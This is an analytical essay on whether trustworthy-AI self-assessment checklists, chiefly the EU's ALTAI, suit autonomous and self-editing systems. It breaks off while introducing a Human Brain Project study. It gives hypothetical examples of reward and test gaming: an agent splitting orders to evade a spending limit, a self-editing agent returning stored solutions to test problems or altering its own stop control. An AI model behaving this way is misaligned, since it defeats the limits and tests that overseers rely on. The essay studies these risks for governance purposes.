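# Can trustworthy-AI self-assessment checklists govern autonomous and self-improving systems?

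## What are these checklists, and what kind of system were they written for?

A self-assessment checklist for artificial intelligence (AI) is a list of questions that an organisation answers about its own AI system, without outside verification. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use these checklists to judge whether a system deserves trust. The questions cover accuracy, privacy, bias, security and how to switch the system off. The best-known European example is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which an expert group of the European Commission published in July 2020.

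When the group wrote it, the typical AI product did one job under human supervision and changed little until its engineers released a new version. Organisations now also run systems that work through long chains of steps without a person approving each one, and researchers have built systems that rewrite parts of themselves. Whether organisations can rely on checklists to assess these systems depends on what the checklists contain and what their writers assumed.

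### How the European list came about

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from academia, industry and civil society. The group released draft ethics guidelines that December, drew more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The group started from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and worked them out into seven requirements:

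1. Human agency and oversight: people keep the ability to make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system and step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attack, performs accurately and reproducibly, and has a fallback for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of its data and access to them.
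4. Transparency: the organisation can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know that they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation weighs effects on the environment, on work and on democracy.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

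A developer cannot act on headings this broad, so the guidelines also contained a draft list of questions. According to the European Commission's page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), more than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot of that draft. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Participants could fill in one of two online questionnaires, one for technical readers and one for non-technical readers, or post their experience on the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI also reports fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies.

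The High-Level Expert Group on AI's website *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* sorts the feedback into four areas: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlaps and let users skip questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations and used fewer adjectives that readers might interpret differently. These changes made the list easier to use, but the group's account of the revision mentions no trial of whether two teams would give the same answers about the same system, or whether systems with good answers later had fewer failures.

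### What an organisation fills in, and what it gets back

The group recommends that a mixed team complete the list: designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, the front-line staff who will work with the system, lawyers or compliance officers, and managers. The team may leave out questions that do not fit its system and add others. Before starting, it should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a separate exercise that checks whether the system might discriminate, harm children, misuse personal data or curb free expression. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that private firms seldom perform such assessments and that the online version of ALTAI takes no account of the result, however bad.

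Barry O'Sullivan and his team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork built that online version. Users choose from set answers or type text. Some questions describe the system, others feed the recommendations, and at certain points the organisation rates its own compliance with a requirement. The tool then draws a radar diagram showing the self-assessed level for each of the seven requirements and lists recommendations for improvement. Radclyffe and colleagues note that users never learn how much each question contributes to the score or what the tool does with typed answers. They also note that the tool doesn't adjust for the stakes, although in aviation, for example, software that allocates seats needs less governance than software that controls the flight.

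*How to complete ALTAI*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's instructions, describes the results as the organisation's own assessment, confidential to the user and meant only to help the organisation find areas for improvement. In the printed list's disclaimer, the group's members "do not offer any guarantee as to the compliance of an AI system" with the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for losses that follow from relying on the results. These caveats fit the method, because the diagram summarises an organisation's answers and no one outside the organisation has looked at the evidence behind them. A high score for robustness therefore shows that a team believes its system is robust, but not whether that belief is well founded.

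Radclyffe and colleagues still consider the list an advance because it moved the discussion from principles to procedures and gave organisations a starting point. They also acknowledge the objection that people should not assess their own work, and they expect independent auditors to become necessary.

Other governments' checklists vary in whether they are compulsory and how their use is checked. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary like ALTAI, and no outsider verifies how an organisation applies either one. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. Departments must publish the results, and experts must review any system whose score puts it at a higher level of impact. Singapore's AI Verify, which dates from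 2022, is voluntary, but it combines questions about process with software tests that a company runs on its own model. ALTAI remains voluntary under the EU AI Act, although the Act's preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) observes.

### Autonomy, adaptation, self-modification and self-improvement

In practice, a system can have some of these four properties without the others, though people often group them under a phrase such as "advanced AI". Each property also causes different problems for a checklist.

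Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route through a flat while its owner is out is highly autonomous. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a method for evaluating AI in companies, divides autonomy into five levels. At the first level, the system answers questions. At the second, it drafts text with citations for people to edit. At the third, it runs a workflow with tools such as search and rule checks. At the fourth, it works through many steps with human checkpoints. At the fifth, it acts directly on other systems, and people review what it did afterwards. The method grades consequence on a separate scale, from internal and reversible errors up to regulatory, customer or financial harm. Separating the two seems right, because the vacuum cleaner is highly autonomous but its mistakes do little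 harm.

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in use, through further training, stored memory or new tools. For example, a phone keyboard adapts its suggestions as it learns its owner's slang and friends' names, while the program that makes the suggestions stays as the manufacturer wrote it. ALTAI's glossary uses "self-learning" for systems that find patterns in training data without supervision. The entry describes how engineers trained a model and doesn't cover whether the model changes once people use it.

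A self-modifying system also changes its own code, instructions, tools or weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). For example, an office assistant program might add a standing rule to its own instruction file after its user twice corrects how it writes dates. The rule would then affect every later document, including those where it is wrong.

A self-improving system is a self-modifying system whose changes raise its own capability or that of its successor. For example, a coding assistant improves itself if it adopts an instruction to always run the tests before handing in its work, and then solves more problems that it has not seen before. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that self-modification alone does not guarantee improvement, because a reported gain may come from a flawed test and the system's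 earlier abilities may decay.

Pu and colleagues reserve the term *recursive* self-improvement for a narrower case, which they define with two equations:

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ; hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here h is the policy, or the way the system handles its tasks, and t counts the cycles of improvement. B is the set of preferences that govern how the system learns, such as its rule for choosing training examples. In the first equation, the learning process A uses new experience E to turn the old policy into a new one. In the second, an update procedure U revises B using feedback F on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The process is recursive because U can also replace itself, and the replacement then governs the next cycle.

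They illustrate the difference with three versions of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. The first gives itself an instruction to run tests, which changes h. The second rewrites its rule for selecting training examples so that later training includes more corrected mistakes, which changes B. The third rewrites its procedure for revising such rules, so that it searches among several candidates instead of proposing a single rule from a count of failures. Only the third counts as recursive, because it has changed how its later changes will come about. The ordinary self-improvement in the first two versions already raises many issues for a checklist to address.

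### What the lists take for granted

ALTAI is well suited to systems like AgeX, a tool that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes how AgeX's developers completed the checklist. Under the human oversight requirement, they noted that AgeX makes no autonomous decisions and that dental experts remain responsible for the outcome. They saw a need to attend to the tool's environmental footprint and concluded that most of the other requirements called for no further changes. An outside assessor might have been less satisfied, but the questions made sense for AgeX. It was clear what the tool was, what it was for and who was responsible for it, and it would presumably be the same tool a week later.

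Checklists of this kind share four assumptions about the system being assessed. They assume it is bounded, so that an assessor can say what is part of it and what is not. They assume it has a known owner, since nearly every question in ALTAI addresses an organisation that designed the system or controls its use. They assume it has a stated purpose, because a team can judge accuracy or fairness only for a particular task. And they assume its behaviour is stable between reviews, so that an answer given in March still holds in September. All four rest on the premise that an AI system can itself be an object of human trust, which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* finds in the expert group's guidelines and calls non-trivial. If a system can be trusted in this way, people have to be able to recognise it as the same system later.

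The expert group allowed for systems that change, and ALTAI includes questions about continual learning and about when a change calls for a new review. It assumes that changes happen at moments people notice, and slowly enough for a team to reconvene, which is more plausible than assuming that systems never change.

Even that can fail with fairly ordinary software. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026) looks back on SHAPES, a European project in which mixed teams applied ALTAI to technologies for healthcare and ageing. None of these systems was close to rewriting itself, but they kept changing during the pilots, and the teams usually assessed them at a single point in time. Several also exchanged data with outside sources and older software, which made their boundaries hard to draw. The evidence is modest, since the paper is a preprint without peer review and relies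 on earlier reports from the pilots instead of new data.

### How far systems have moved since 2020

The most widely used measure of how much work AI models can do unaided comes from METR, a research organisation that tests this. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the January 2026 figures from METR (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stood at about three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more. These figures have important limits, though none would bring the latest one back to minutes. METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and a success rate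 of one half is far too low for most jobs that an organisation would want to leave unattended. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%. A correction that March lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR also warns that it may skip models or measure them late, so the tracker can trail the newest releases. A time horizon also measures what a model can do alone, which is different from what its owner permits it to do alone.

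### The dispute

Some hold that the checklists' questions are general enough to still apply, since any system, however capable, should be safe, fair and open to correction. Pu and colleagues take a version of this view, basing their account of trustworthiness partly on the expert group's guidelines and maintaining that the established requirements "remain relevant" to recursive self-improvement. But they add that examining a single revision is no longer enough, because later versions inherit the change and a revised update procedure may alter how the system tests those versions.

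Others hold that the questions assume a kind of system that no longer exists. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* leans this way. It describes ALTAI as an early prototype whose core assumptions, including bounded behaviour and identifiable points of human oversight, may fail for more advanced systems. It would still keep the list's habits of documentation, human oversight and consultation as the base of something larger. Taken literally, the claim that such systems no longer exist is also too strong. AgeX is a 2026 product, and the three pilot uses in *EnterpriseVal*, which include drafting credit memos, all sit at the second or third of its five levels of autonomy. The disagreement is about systems more advanced than these.

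If a system can change itself, whether a checklist answer stays true depends largely on what the answer describes. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework that still follows ALTAI's requirements, separates technical measures, such as a feature or module of the system, from organisational ones, such as a policy or management structure. A company that has named the person responsible for a system can truthfully repeat that answer after the system has rewritten its own instructions. But its answer about accuracy describes the version its engineers tested, and may not hold for the rewritten one.

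## What does the EU checklist ask about autonomous and self-learning systems?

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) counts 69 questions in ALTAI, excluding sub-questions. Most of them would suit any software that handles personal data or affects people's lives. Only about half a dozen deal directly with systems that act alone or keep changing after release, and these matter most when an organisation applies the list to an agent or to software that rewrites itself.

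### The questions

In the section on human oversight, the team first ticks whichever of four statements apply to its system. One is that the system is "self-learning or autonomous". The other three describe how people oversee it. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop can intervene during design and then monitors operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides when, if ever, to use it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI notes that intervening in every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, so it did not expect a person to approve each step.

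Later in the checklist, the team states whether it has provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether it has taken any oversight and control measures that reflect the system's self-learning or autonomous nature.

The checklist starts poorly by using one box for both autonomy and self-learning, because a tick doesn't show which safeguards a system needs. The same tick covers a program that trades shares unattended by fixed rules, which needs limits on what it may do, and a spam filter that retrains every hour while an engineer watches, which needs checks on how it has changed.

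The requirement on technical robustness and safety adds three more questions. One is whether the team has a mechanism for deciding when a change to the system calls for a new review. That review covers only robustness and safety, so a loan model that became less fair to older applicants after retraining, but stayed as accurate overall, might never trigger it. Another is whether the system's own operation can invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training. A navigation app does this when it sends so many drivers down a quiet street that the street becomes busy.

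The third question is whether the system uses online continual learning, meaning that it keeps learning in use. If it does, the team should consider whether it might learn "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function", which is the number that training pushes a model to raise. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each gram of dust it picks up could learn to empty its bag onto the carpet and start again. This follow-up question is good but oddly placed, because a team whose system doesn't learn in use never reaches it, even though the robot might have learned the trick in the factory.

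Under accountability, the list asks whether the organisation has a process for continuously monitoring the system's adherence to ALTAI, and whether any outside auditors stay involved after development ends. The High-Level Expert Group on AI clearly meant assessment to be ongoing. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had already described assessment as a circular process in which no step is conclusive.

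### What the glossary means by its terms

ALTAI's glossary defines "self-learning" by how a model was trained, which gives odd results. Most large language models learn by predicting the next word in unlabelled text, so they count as self-learning even if their weights never change again. A model retrained every night on labelled examples does not count, even though it keeps changing. In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI seems to have used the word more naturally, to mean systems that keep learning. It warned there that malicious data can change a system's behaviour and that this matters especially for self-learning systems.

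The entry for autonomous systems describes them as performing tasks "without external influence". Hardly any agent would qualify, because every email or web page that an agent reads influences what it does next. The group presumably meant "without human direction". The entry also speaks of "a high degree of autonomy" without saying how high, whereas the draft set out five levels:

1. The system responds to a stimulus in ways its developers programmed.
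2. It learns, but within a model of its field that the developers supplied.
3. It compares such a model with what its sensors report, and data drive its behaviour.
4. It works from a picture of the world that it forms through its sensors, and sets its own plans for reaching given goals.
5. It also has to understand the rules and conventions of its surroundings.

None of the levels describes a system that alters its own program. At the second level, the draft assigns responsibility to the developer because the basic assumptions are hard-coded, a reason that no longer holds if the system can edit its code.

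The glossary names one main problem with continual learning, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training interferes with what a model learned before. For example, a classifier just trained on scans from a new machine may get worse at scans from the old one. Engineers can look for this by repeating earlier tests. The dust-spilling robot has the opposite problem. It has become very good at something nobody wanted, and repeating the old tests may only confirm its high score. The glossary doesn't cover that problem, or systems that change how they learn, which is the step Pu and colleagues call "recursive" and reserve the word for.

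The definition of an AI system is broader than these entries. It covers both hand-written rules and learned numerical models, and it includes systems that may adapt after analysing the effects of their earlier actions. But it also describes AI systems as "designed by humans", and an AI developer is defined as "someone" who performs tasks such as writing and maintaining source code. When software edits itself, there may be no person performing those tasks. Most readers would probably stretch the definition to include the people who started the process. That stretch still matters, because most of ALTAI's questions are addressed to "you" and concern what you did.

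In the glossary's entry on human oversight, the High-Level Expert Group on AI holds that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, "the more extensive testing and stricter governance is required". The draft tied this rule to how much autonomy people give a system. The later wording is better because people can lose oversight without giving the system more autonomy, for example when it works faster than anyone can read its log.

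Yet the list has no question about whether the team followed this rule. Under the rule, a team with an unattended agent should test more than it otherwise would, but the rule doesn't specify how much more, or at what point testing can no longer make up for the missing oversight. It also assumes that the version tested is the version in use.

### How self-improvement dropped out of the Guidelines

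The expert group did once discuss systems that improve themselves. The law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* reports that an early leaked version contained "Red Lines", a list of applications that should not happen on EU territory. The draft published in December 2018 called them "critical concerns" instead and noted that the group's members had not agreed how far, if at all, the items raised concerns.

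The High-Level Expert Group on AI warned that its subsection on longer-term concerns had proven "highly controversial". The group gave three examples, all of which it placed in the very distant future: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving Artificial General Intelligence". In a footnote, it defined the third as a general intelligence that can develop another, potentially more powerful generation of general intelligence. Such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived such a complex process. The group considered the probability very low and the possible harm very high, and wanted research to reduce the uncertainty.

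The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final Guidelines, published that April, kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which still advised readers to bear unknown risks in mind and called for regular assessments of these topics. The examples moved to a footnote, which added superintelligence and transformative AI and noted that many people believe the examples to be unrealistic. The final Guidelines dropped recursive self-improvement from the list, along with the argument about goals that fail to survive the process. ALTAI, published fifteen months later, contains no question on any of these subjects.

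The group's cut is understandable, since a hospital choosing software to sort X-rays has no use for a question about general intelligence. The draft's footnote would not have covered today's cases either, because it expressly excluded systems that improve their internal models by gathering experience step by step. A coding assistant that rewrites its own instruction file is far less capable than the systems the footnote described, but it changes too much for most of the checklist's questions to fit. The footnote's reasoning still applies to it. Careful work by the designers on one version does not guarantee anything about the versions the system makes for itself, and that point would have been worth keeping even without the reference to general intelligence.

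ALTAI also dropped some practical material from the draft. The draft made "Governance of AI Autonomy" one of ten requirements, with six questions. One asked in what ways the system does not rely on human oversight or control, which a team cannot answer with a tick. Another asked who in the organisation is responsible for verifying that people can govern the system properly. Under safety, the draft called for formal mechanisms to measure and guide a system's adaptability, and ALTAI has no such item. ALTAI added the questions about review after a change, invalidated assumptions and continual learning. For ordinary learning systems, these additions probably outweigh the losses.

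### A car that retrains overnight

Borg and colleagues put these questions to a system that was meant to change. They applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype of an emergency brake for pedestrians. Its radar looks for an imminent collision, and if a neural network then finds a pedestrian in the camera image, the car brakes. The eight researchers, from a research institute, a university and an engineering company, answered on behalf of an invented supplier called Company X and planned four versions of the product:

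- SMIRK-MVP trains only on synthetic images and works on a straight road in perfect conditions, with a single pedestrian.
- SMIRK-Local handles a wider range of roads and weather and needs no network connection.
- SMIRK-Remote uploads data every night, and the company uses the data to train better networks and sends them to the whole fleet.
- SMIRK-Federated retrains its network in each car overnight and shares the updates with other cars.

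The answers to ALTAI's questions differed between versions. One question is how the organisation detects and responds to unwanted behaviour. In the first two versions, engineers cannot inspect the car's decisions because the car is not connected to anything. The later two record what the system saw and did. SMIRK-Federated can also learn from a pedestrian it missed by comparing its decision with the driver's braking. To learn from unnecessary braking, it would need the driver to report the mistake, perhaps with a button.

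In answer to the question about invalidated assumptions, Borg and colleagues cite the machine-learning principle that changing anything changes everything. Engineers cannot isolate an improvement to a neural network, so adding a few training images may worsen its other predictions. Company X would therefore run automated tests on every newly trained network and compare the results with those of earlier networks. For SMIRK-Federated, it would do so both in the car and in the cloud.

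The researchers' other answers were weaker. On continual learning, they pointed to a "safety cage", a component that rejects camera images unlike the training data and asks the driver to take over. But the cage screens only the network's inputs, so it would miss a network that had learned a bad way to score well on ordinary images, which is the problem ALTAI's question is about. To decide when a change calls for a new review, they relied on certification under two car safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For continuous monitoring, they proposed repeating ALTAI much as the company would repeat its certification. Neither procedure seems able to keep up with a network that changes every night.

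The researchers concluded that ALTAI often looks like a checklist for a complete product. They asked for separate variants for the concept, development and operation stages, and for better support for reassessment. Their study is good evidence that the questions can prompt sensible plans for a learning system. It can't show that the plans would work, because the company was fictional, SMIRK was still under development, and people who knew and liked the project wrote the answers.

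### Six questions and three systems

Even SMIRK-Federated changes within narrow limits. Its weights move, but the task, the sensors and the program around the network stay as the engineers left them. Three invented systems cover a wider range:

- (a) A hospital's image classifier marks chest X-rays that may show pneumonia. It trained on labelled scans, a radiologist reads every image as well, and the manufacturer releases a new version about once a year.
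- (b) A company's purchasing agent reads email, searches suppliers' websites and places orders up to a spending limit. It runs on a language model from an outside vendor and writes itself notes that it consults in later tasks.
- (c) A maintenance agent fixes faults in a company's software and may also edit its own code, instructions and tools. It runs on a bought-in model too, works through the night, and keeps any edit that raises its score on a set of test problems.

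Taken literally, the six questions are easy to answer for all three. They ask whether the team took, ensured, developed, considered or established something, and even a brief discussion of invalid assumptions counts as considering them. An outsider wants to know whether the measure works on the system now in use, so the table sorts the answers by that standard. An answer is determinate if the team can settle it and the system cannot make it false just by running. It is true only for now if the team can settle it today but the system may make it false by running normally. A question is unanswerable if the team lacks what it needs to settle it.

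| Question | (a) Image classifier | (b) Purchasing agent | (c) Self-editing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls that reflect a self-learning or autonomous nature | Determinate | True only for now | True only for now |
| Stop button or safe way to abort | Determinate | True only for now | Determinate if the system cannot edit the control |
| Mechanism for deciding when a change needs a new review | Determinate | True only for now | Determinate if every edit triggers a review |
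| Whether operation can invalidate training assumptions | True only for now | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |
| Continual learning and unusual ways to score well | Determinate | Unanswerable as worded | True only for now |
| Continuous monitoring of adherence to the list | Determinate | True only for now | Unanswerable unless the edits pause |

The classifier does well, with one exception. Once radiologists trust its marks, they may start sending it only the difficult scans, so the mix of patients no longer matches its training data. A checklist answer can therefore become outdated even for an ordinary product whose software doesn't change.

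The question about a stop button is harder to answer for the purchasing agent than for a simpler system. Anyone can halt the program, but it is harder to abort an operation safely when the agent has already placed two of three orders, and the notes that led it astray will still be there when it restarts. The team can work out a procedure for each tool the agent has today, but it must do so again for each new one. The team's review mechanism has a similar weakness. A new model from the vendor is an obvious trigger, but the agent's notes change with every task, so the team must either treat each note as a change that triggers a review or decide in advance that notes don't count.

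Two of the answers about the agent have problems beyond being temporary. The company bought the model and doesn't know what data or assumptions went into it, so it can't tell whether the agent's work undermines them. The question about continual learning doesn't quite fit either. The notes let the agent take in new knowledge, as the glossary's definition requires, but no training happens and the agent has no objective function in use, only instructions. Two honest teams could therefore give opposite answers. A team that answers no skips the warning about unusual methods, which it might well need, because an agent with a spending limit could learn to split one large order into two small ones.

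That same warning applies much better to the self-editing agent. The agent has an explicit score, so the team can ask what would raise it without any real improvement, such as an edit that recognises the test problems and returns stored solutions. The team can check tonight's version only for tricks they have already thought of, and they will have to repeat the check on tomorrow's version.

The team can answer the question about a stop control more firmly for the self-editing agent than for the purchasing agent, provided that the control sits on a separate machine and the agent has no permission to alter it. If the control is part of the code that the agent edits, the answer holds only until the next edit. A small edit may have large effects, so the team can't tell by looking at an edit whether it matters. It can still give a firm answer to the review question by making every edit wait for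 a review, but the agent will then be much slower. Without such a rule, a mixed team of lawyers, managers and engineers will take days to complete the list while the agent makes new edits every night, and each finished assessment will describe a version that is no longer running.

Other assessors might classify a few of these cells differently, particularly in the middle column, but they would find it hard to make the second and third columns look like the first.

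### Are the questions technology-neutral?

Defenders of the list can reply that its technology-neutral questions, which state an aim and leave the means open, should outlast any particular kind of AI. Borg and colleagues make this point about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which they say will not soon become obsolete because it largely specifies what organisations must do, not how. Much the same is true of ALTAI. A stop button, for example, makes as much sense for hand-written rules as for a neural network. The four versions of SMIRK also support this view, since the same questions produced different and mostly sensible answers as the system moved from fixed to learning.

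But neutrality is a drawback even for conventional products. Company X had to add a separate privacy standard to learn how to satisfy the regulation, and the researchers wanted ALTAI to be more specific too, with versions for fields such as medicine, finance and cars.

The table points to a more serious difficulty. The questions allow for any method of building a system, but they assume that people are the ones building it. Most are about what "you" did to "the AI system", with the verb in the past tense and the system in the singular. This wording suits the classifier, where the manufacturer makes every change and each version has a number, but not the self-editing agent, which makes changes that nobody in the organisation decided on and may have gone through several versions since anyone there last checked it.

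The problem is only partly one of grammar. The team could read each question as asking whether it has set up something that will bind later versions too. That reading works for the stop control, and it works for the review mechanism with some loss of speed. It fails for the question about training assumptions, because the team can't use a control outside the agent to find out what the next version will assume, and the company doesn't know what assumptions were built into the vendor's model in the first place.

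The claim of neutrality is therefore right about some of the questions. Whether it holds depends more on whether the system can alter what the answer describes, or change too quickly for it to keep up, than on whether the measure is technical or organisational. The answer about the stop control, a technical measure, can last, while the answer about continuous monitoring, an organisational process, fails for the self-editing agent as long as the edits continue. A company that moves its stop control, edit log and test problems out of the agent's reach can therefore give firmer answers about them without any change to ALTAI's wording.

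## Do assessors agree, and does a score predict anything?

Even where a checklist question suits the system, two honest assessors may answer it differently. The diagram from ALTAI's online version scores each requirement from zero to four. Anyone using these scores to compare two systems, or two versions of one system, needs to know how much of a score depends on the system and how much on the assessor. Few researchers have studied this. The study that comes closest to testing it found assessors at opposite ends of the scale.

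### What a dependable score would need

Inter-rater reliability is how far independent assessors of the same systems reach the same result. Counting how often they agree is not enough, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two assessors, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the assessors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two assessors each judge the same 100 systems, and each calls 90 adequate and ten inadequate. They agree on 80 systems, but chance would give agreement on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is −0.11. They never agree that a system is inadequate. The same can happen in self-assessment whenever most of the answers are favourable,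 with assessors agreeing on most systems but not on which ones are inadequate.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems:

ICC = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ)

The variance between systems is σ²ₛ, the variance due to differences in assessors' strictness is σ²ₐ, and the remaining variance is σ²ₑ. To estimate these, a study needs many systems and several assessors who each rate every system independently from the same documents.

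Construct validity is whether an instrument measures the property it claims to measure. Assessors could agree perfectly and still all be wrong, for example if they all judged a system's robustness by the length of its documentation. A study of construct validity would compare scores with independent evidence. If the scores are valid, systems with high robustness scores should hold up better when engineers attack them, and users of systems with high transparency scores should know that they are dealing with a machine.

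A score has predictive validity if it forecasts later outcomes, such as failures or incidents. To test this, researchers would have to record the scores before release, agree in advance on what counts as an incident, and then wait for the outcomes.

### Four assessments of one shopping recommender

*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) came closest to a reliability test. The researchers, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, studied a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought off the shelf. It picks items for users based on their browsing, earlier purchases and demographic characteristics.

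The three researchers specialise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, and each completed ALTAI's online version alone. Two of the platform's employees, one in senior management and one in a senior technical role, completed a fourth assessment together. The researchers probably prepared more carefully than most companies would. Before the full assessments, they went through the list together, tried out the human oversight section separately, and discussed the questions they had found unclear.

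The scores still differed widely. For transparency, one researcher gave 0, the other two gave about 3, and the company gave itself about 4. The first researcher also gave 0 for fairness. The second scored most requirements at around 3. The third gave between 3.5 and 4 for societal and environmental well-being, but less than 1 for fairness. The company also gave itself about 4 for privacy, but only 1 to 1.5 for everything else. It does not seem to have been simply flattering itself, since it scored itself much lower on societal well-being than two of the researchers did.

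The assessors came close to agreement only on technical robustness and safety, which they all scored low. These scores are weaker evidence against the recommender than they seem, because the assessors may all have been marking it down for missing information. The researchers had seen no security tests, performance evaluations or description of the training data, and the company's own senior staff could not answer several questions about the product's internals. The assessors might have given the same low scores if the vendor had tested the product thoroughly but not shared the results.

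The online tool adds to the problem because it has no "don't know" option, so an assessor who has seen no fairness tests has to guess. Two assessors who know equally little will enter different answers if one cautiously assumes that nobody ran any tests and the other trusts that a commercial vendor must have.

### How bad is the disagreement?

Tokas and colleagues conclude that inter-rater reliability was low. They could not have calculated a proper agreement coefficient, such as the intraclass correlation (ICC), because they had only one system and so no variance between systems. But if assessors disagreed this much about every system, a rough calculation puts the ICC at 0.25 at most. The four transparency scores (0, 3, 3 and 4) have a variance of 3, and scores between 0 and 4 cannot have a total variance above 4, so real differences between systems could account for at most a quarter of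 the total. Many researchers want an ICC of at least 0.75 before they call agreement good. Averaging scores would help, but it would take nine independent assessors to raise 0.25 to 0.75.

This is a worst case. The transparency scores spanned the whole scale, scores for the other requirements varied less, and there were only four assessments. The true figure could be much better, but nothing in the study supports assuming that it is.

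The assessors lacked documents, which may explain why they disagreed, but they may also have read broad questions differently or held different values. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate these causes. They argue that questions about robustness have factual answers if the documentation is good enough, while questions about fairness and societal well-being require value judgments, on which people may differ even when they know everything about the system.

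That seems right, and researchers could test it by giving half the assessors the vendor's full technical file and the other half only what a customer sees, then having everyone rate the same systems. If scores converged among those with the full file, missing documents would be the main problem. If those assessors agreed about robustness but still disagreed about fairness, values would be the likelier cause. Assessors could also write down how they interpreted each question, which would expose the ambiguous ones. The cause matters to any company whose agent runs on another firm's model, since it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the Norwegian platform. The company could obtain missing documents through a better contract with the vendor, but that would not settle a dispute about what is fair.

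### The healthcare pilots

The SHAPES project has the opposite weakness, with several systems but only one assessor for each. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) covers three of the project's seven pilots. One used a smart mirror and fall sensors to support older people with cognitive decline at home. Another used cameras to track patients' movements during rehabilitation exercises. The third monitored the health of people with chronic conditions, including while they were on holiday. The other four pilots dropped out because they lacked ethics approval or did not complete every phase of the study.

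Transparency was the best-rated requirement across the three cases, and technical robustness and safety was the worst. An earlier conference paper from the project, *SHAPES Project Pilots Self-assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2022), combined two cases and reported the same best and worst. Those two cases are presumably among the later three, so the repeated result adds little evidence.

Accounts differ on who answered the questions. The 2026 preprint *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* describes multidisciplinary teams of technical experts, domain specialists and organisational stakeholders, but Rajamäki and colleagues write that the pilot leaders completed the online tool. In the published reviews of *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, a peer reviewer asked how the pilot participants differed, and the authors replied that only one person represented each pilot,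 on behalf of everyone involved.

The 2023 account is more convincing because it is more specific, the authors repeated it when asked directly, and the preprint contains no new data that could overturn it. The two accounts may also describe different stages. After the leaders had filled in the tool, the project held an online workshop for each pilot, where researchers, developers and healthcare providers discussed the results. Each set of scores still seems to have come from one person. Scores from one person can't show whether the pilots were weak on robustness or their leaders were strict about it.

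### A brain project, a brake and a dental tool

Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, applied ALTAI on a larger scale, in the Human Brain Project. This ten-year European programme in neuroscience and computing had more than 500 people and over €400 million of EU money. In 2021 an ethics review required the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and Leach, who worked on ethics within the project, turned ALTAI into an online survey for every part of it.

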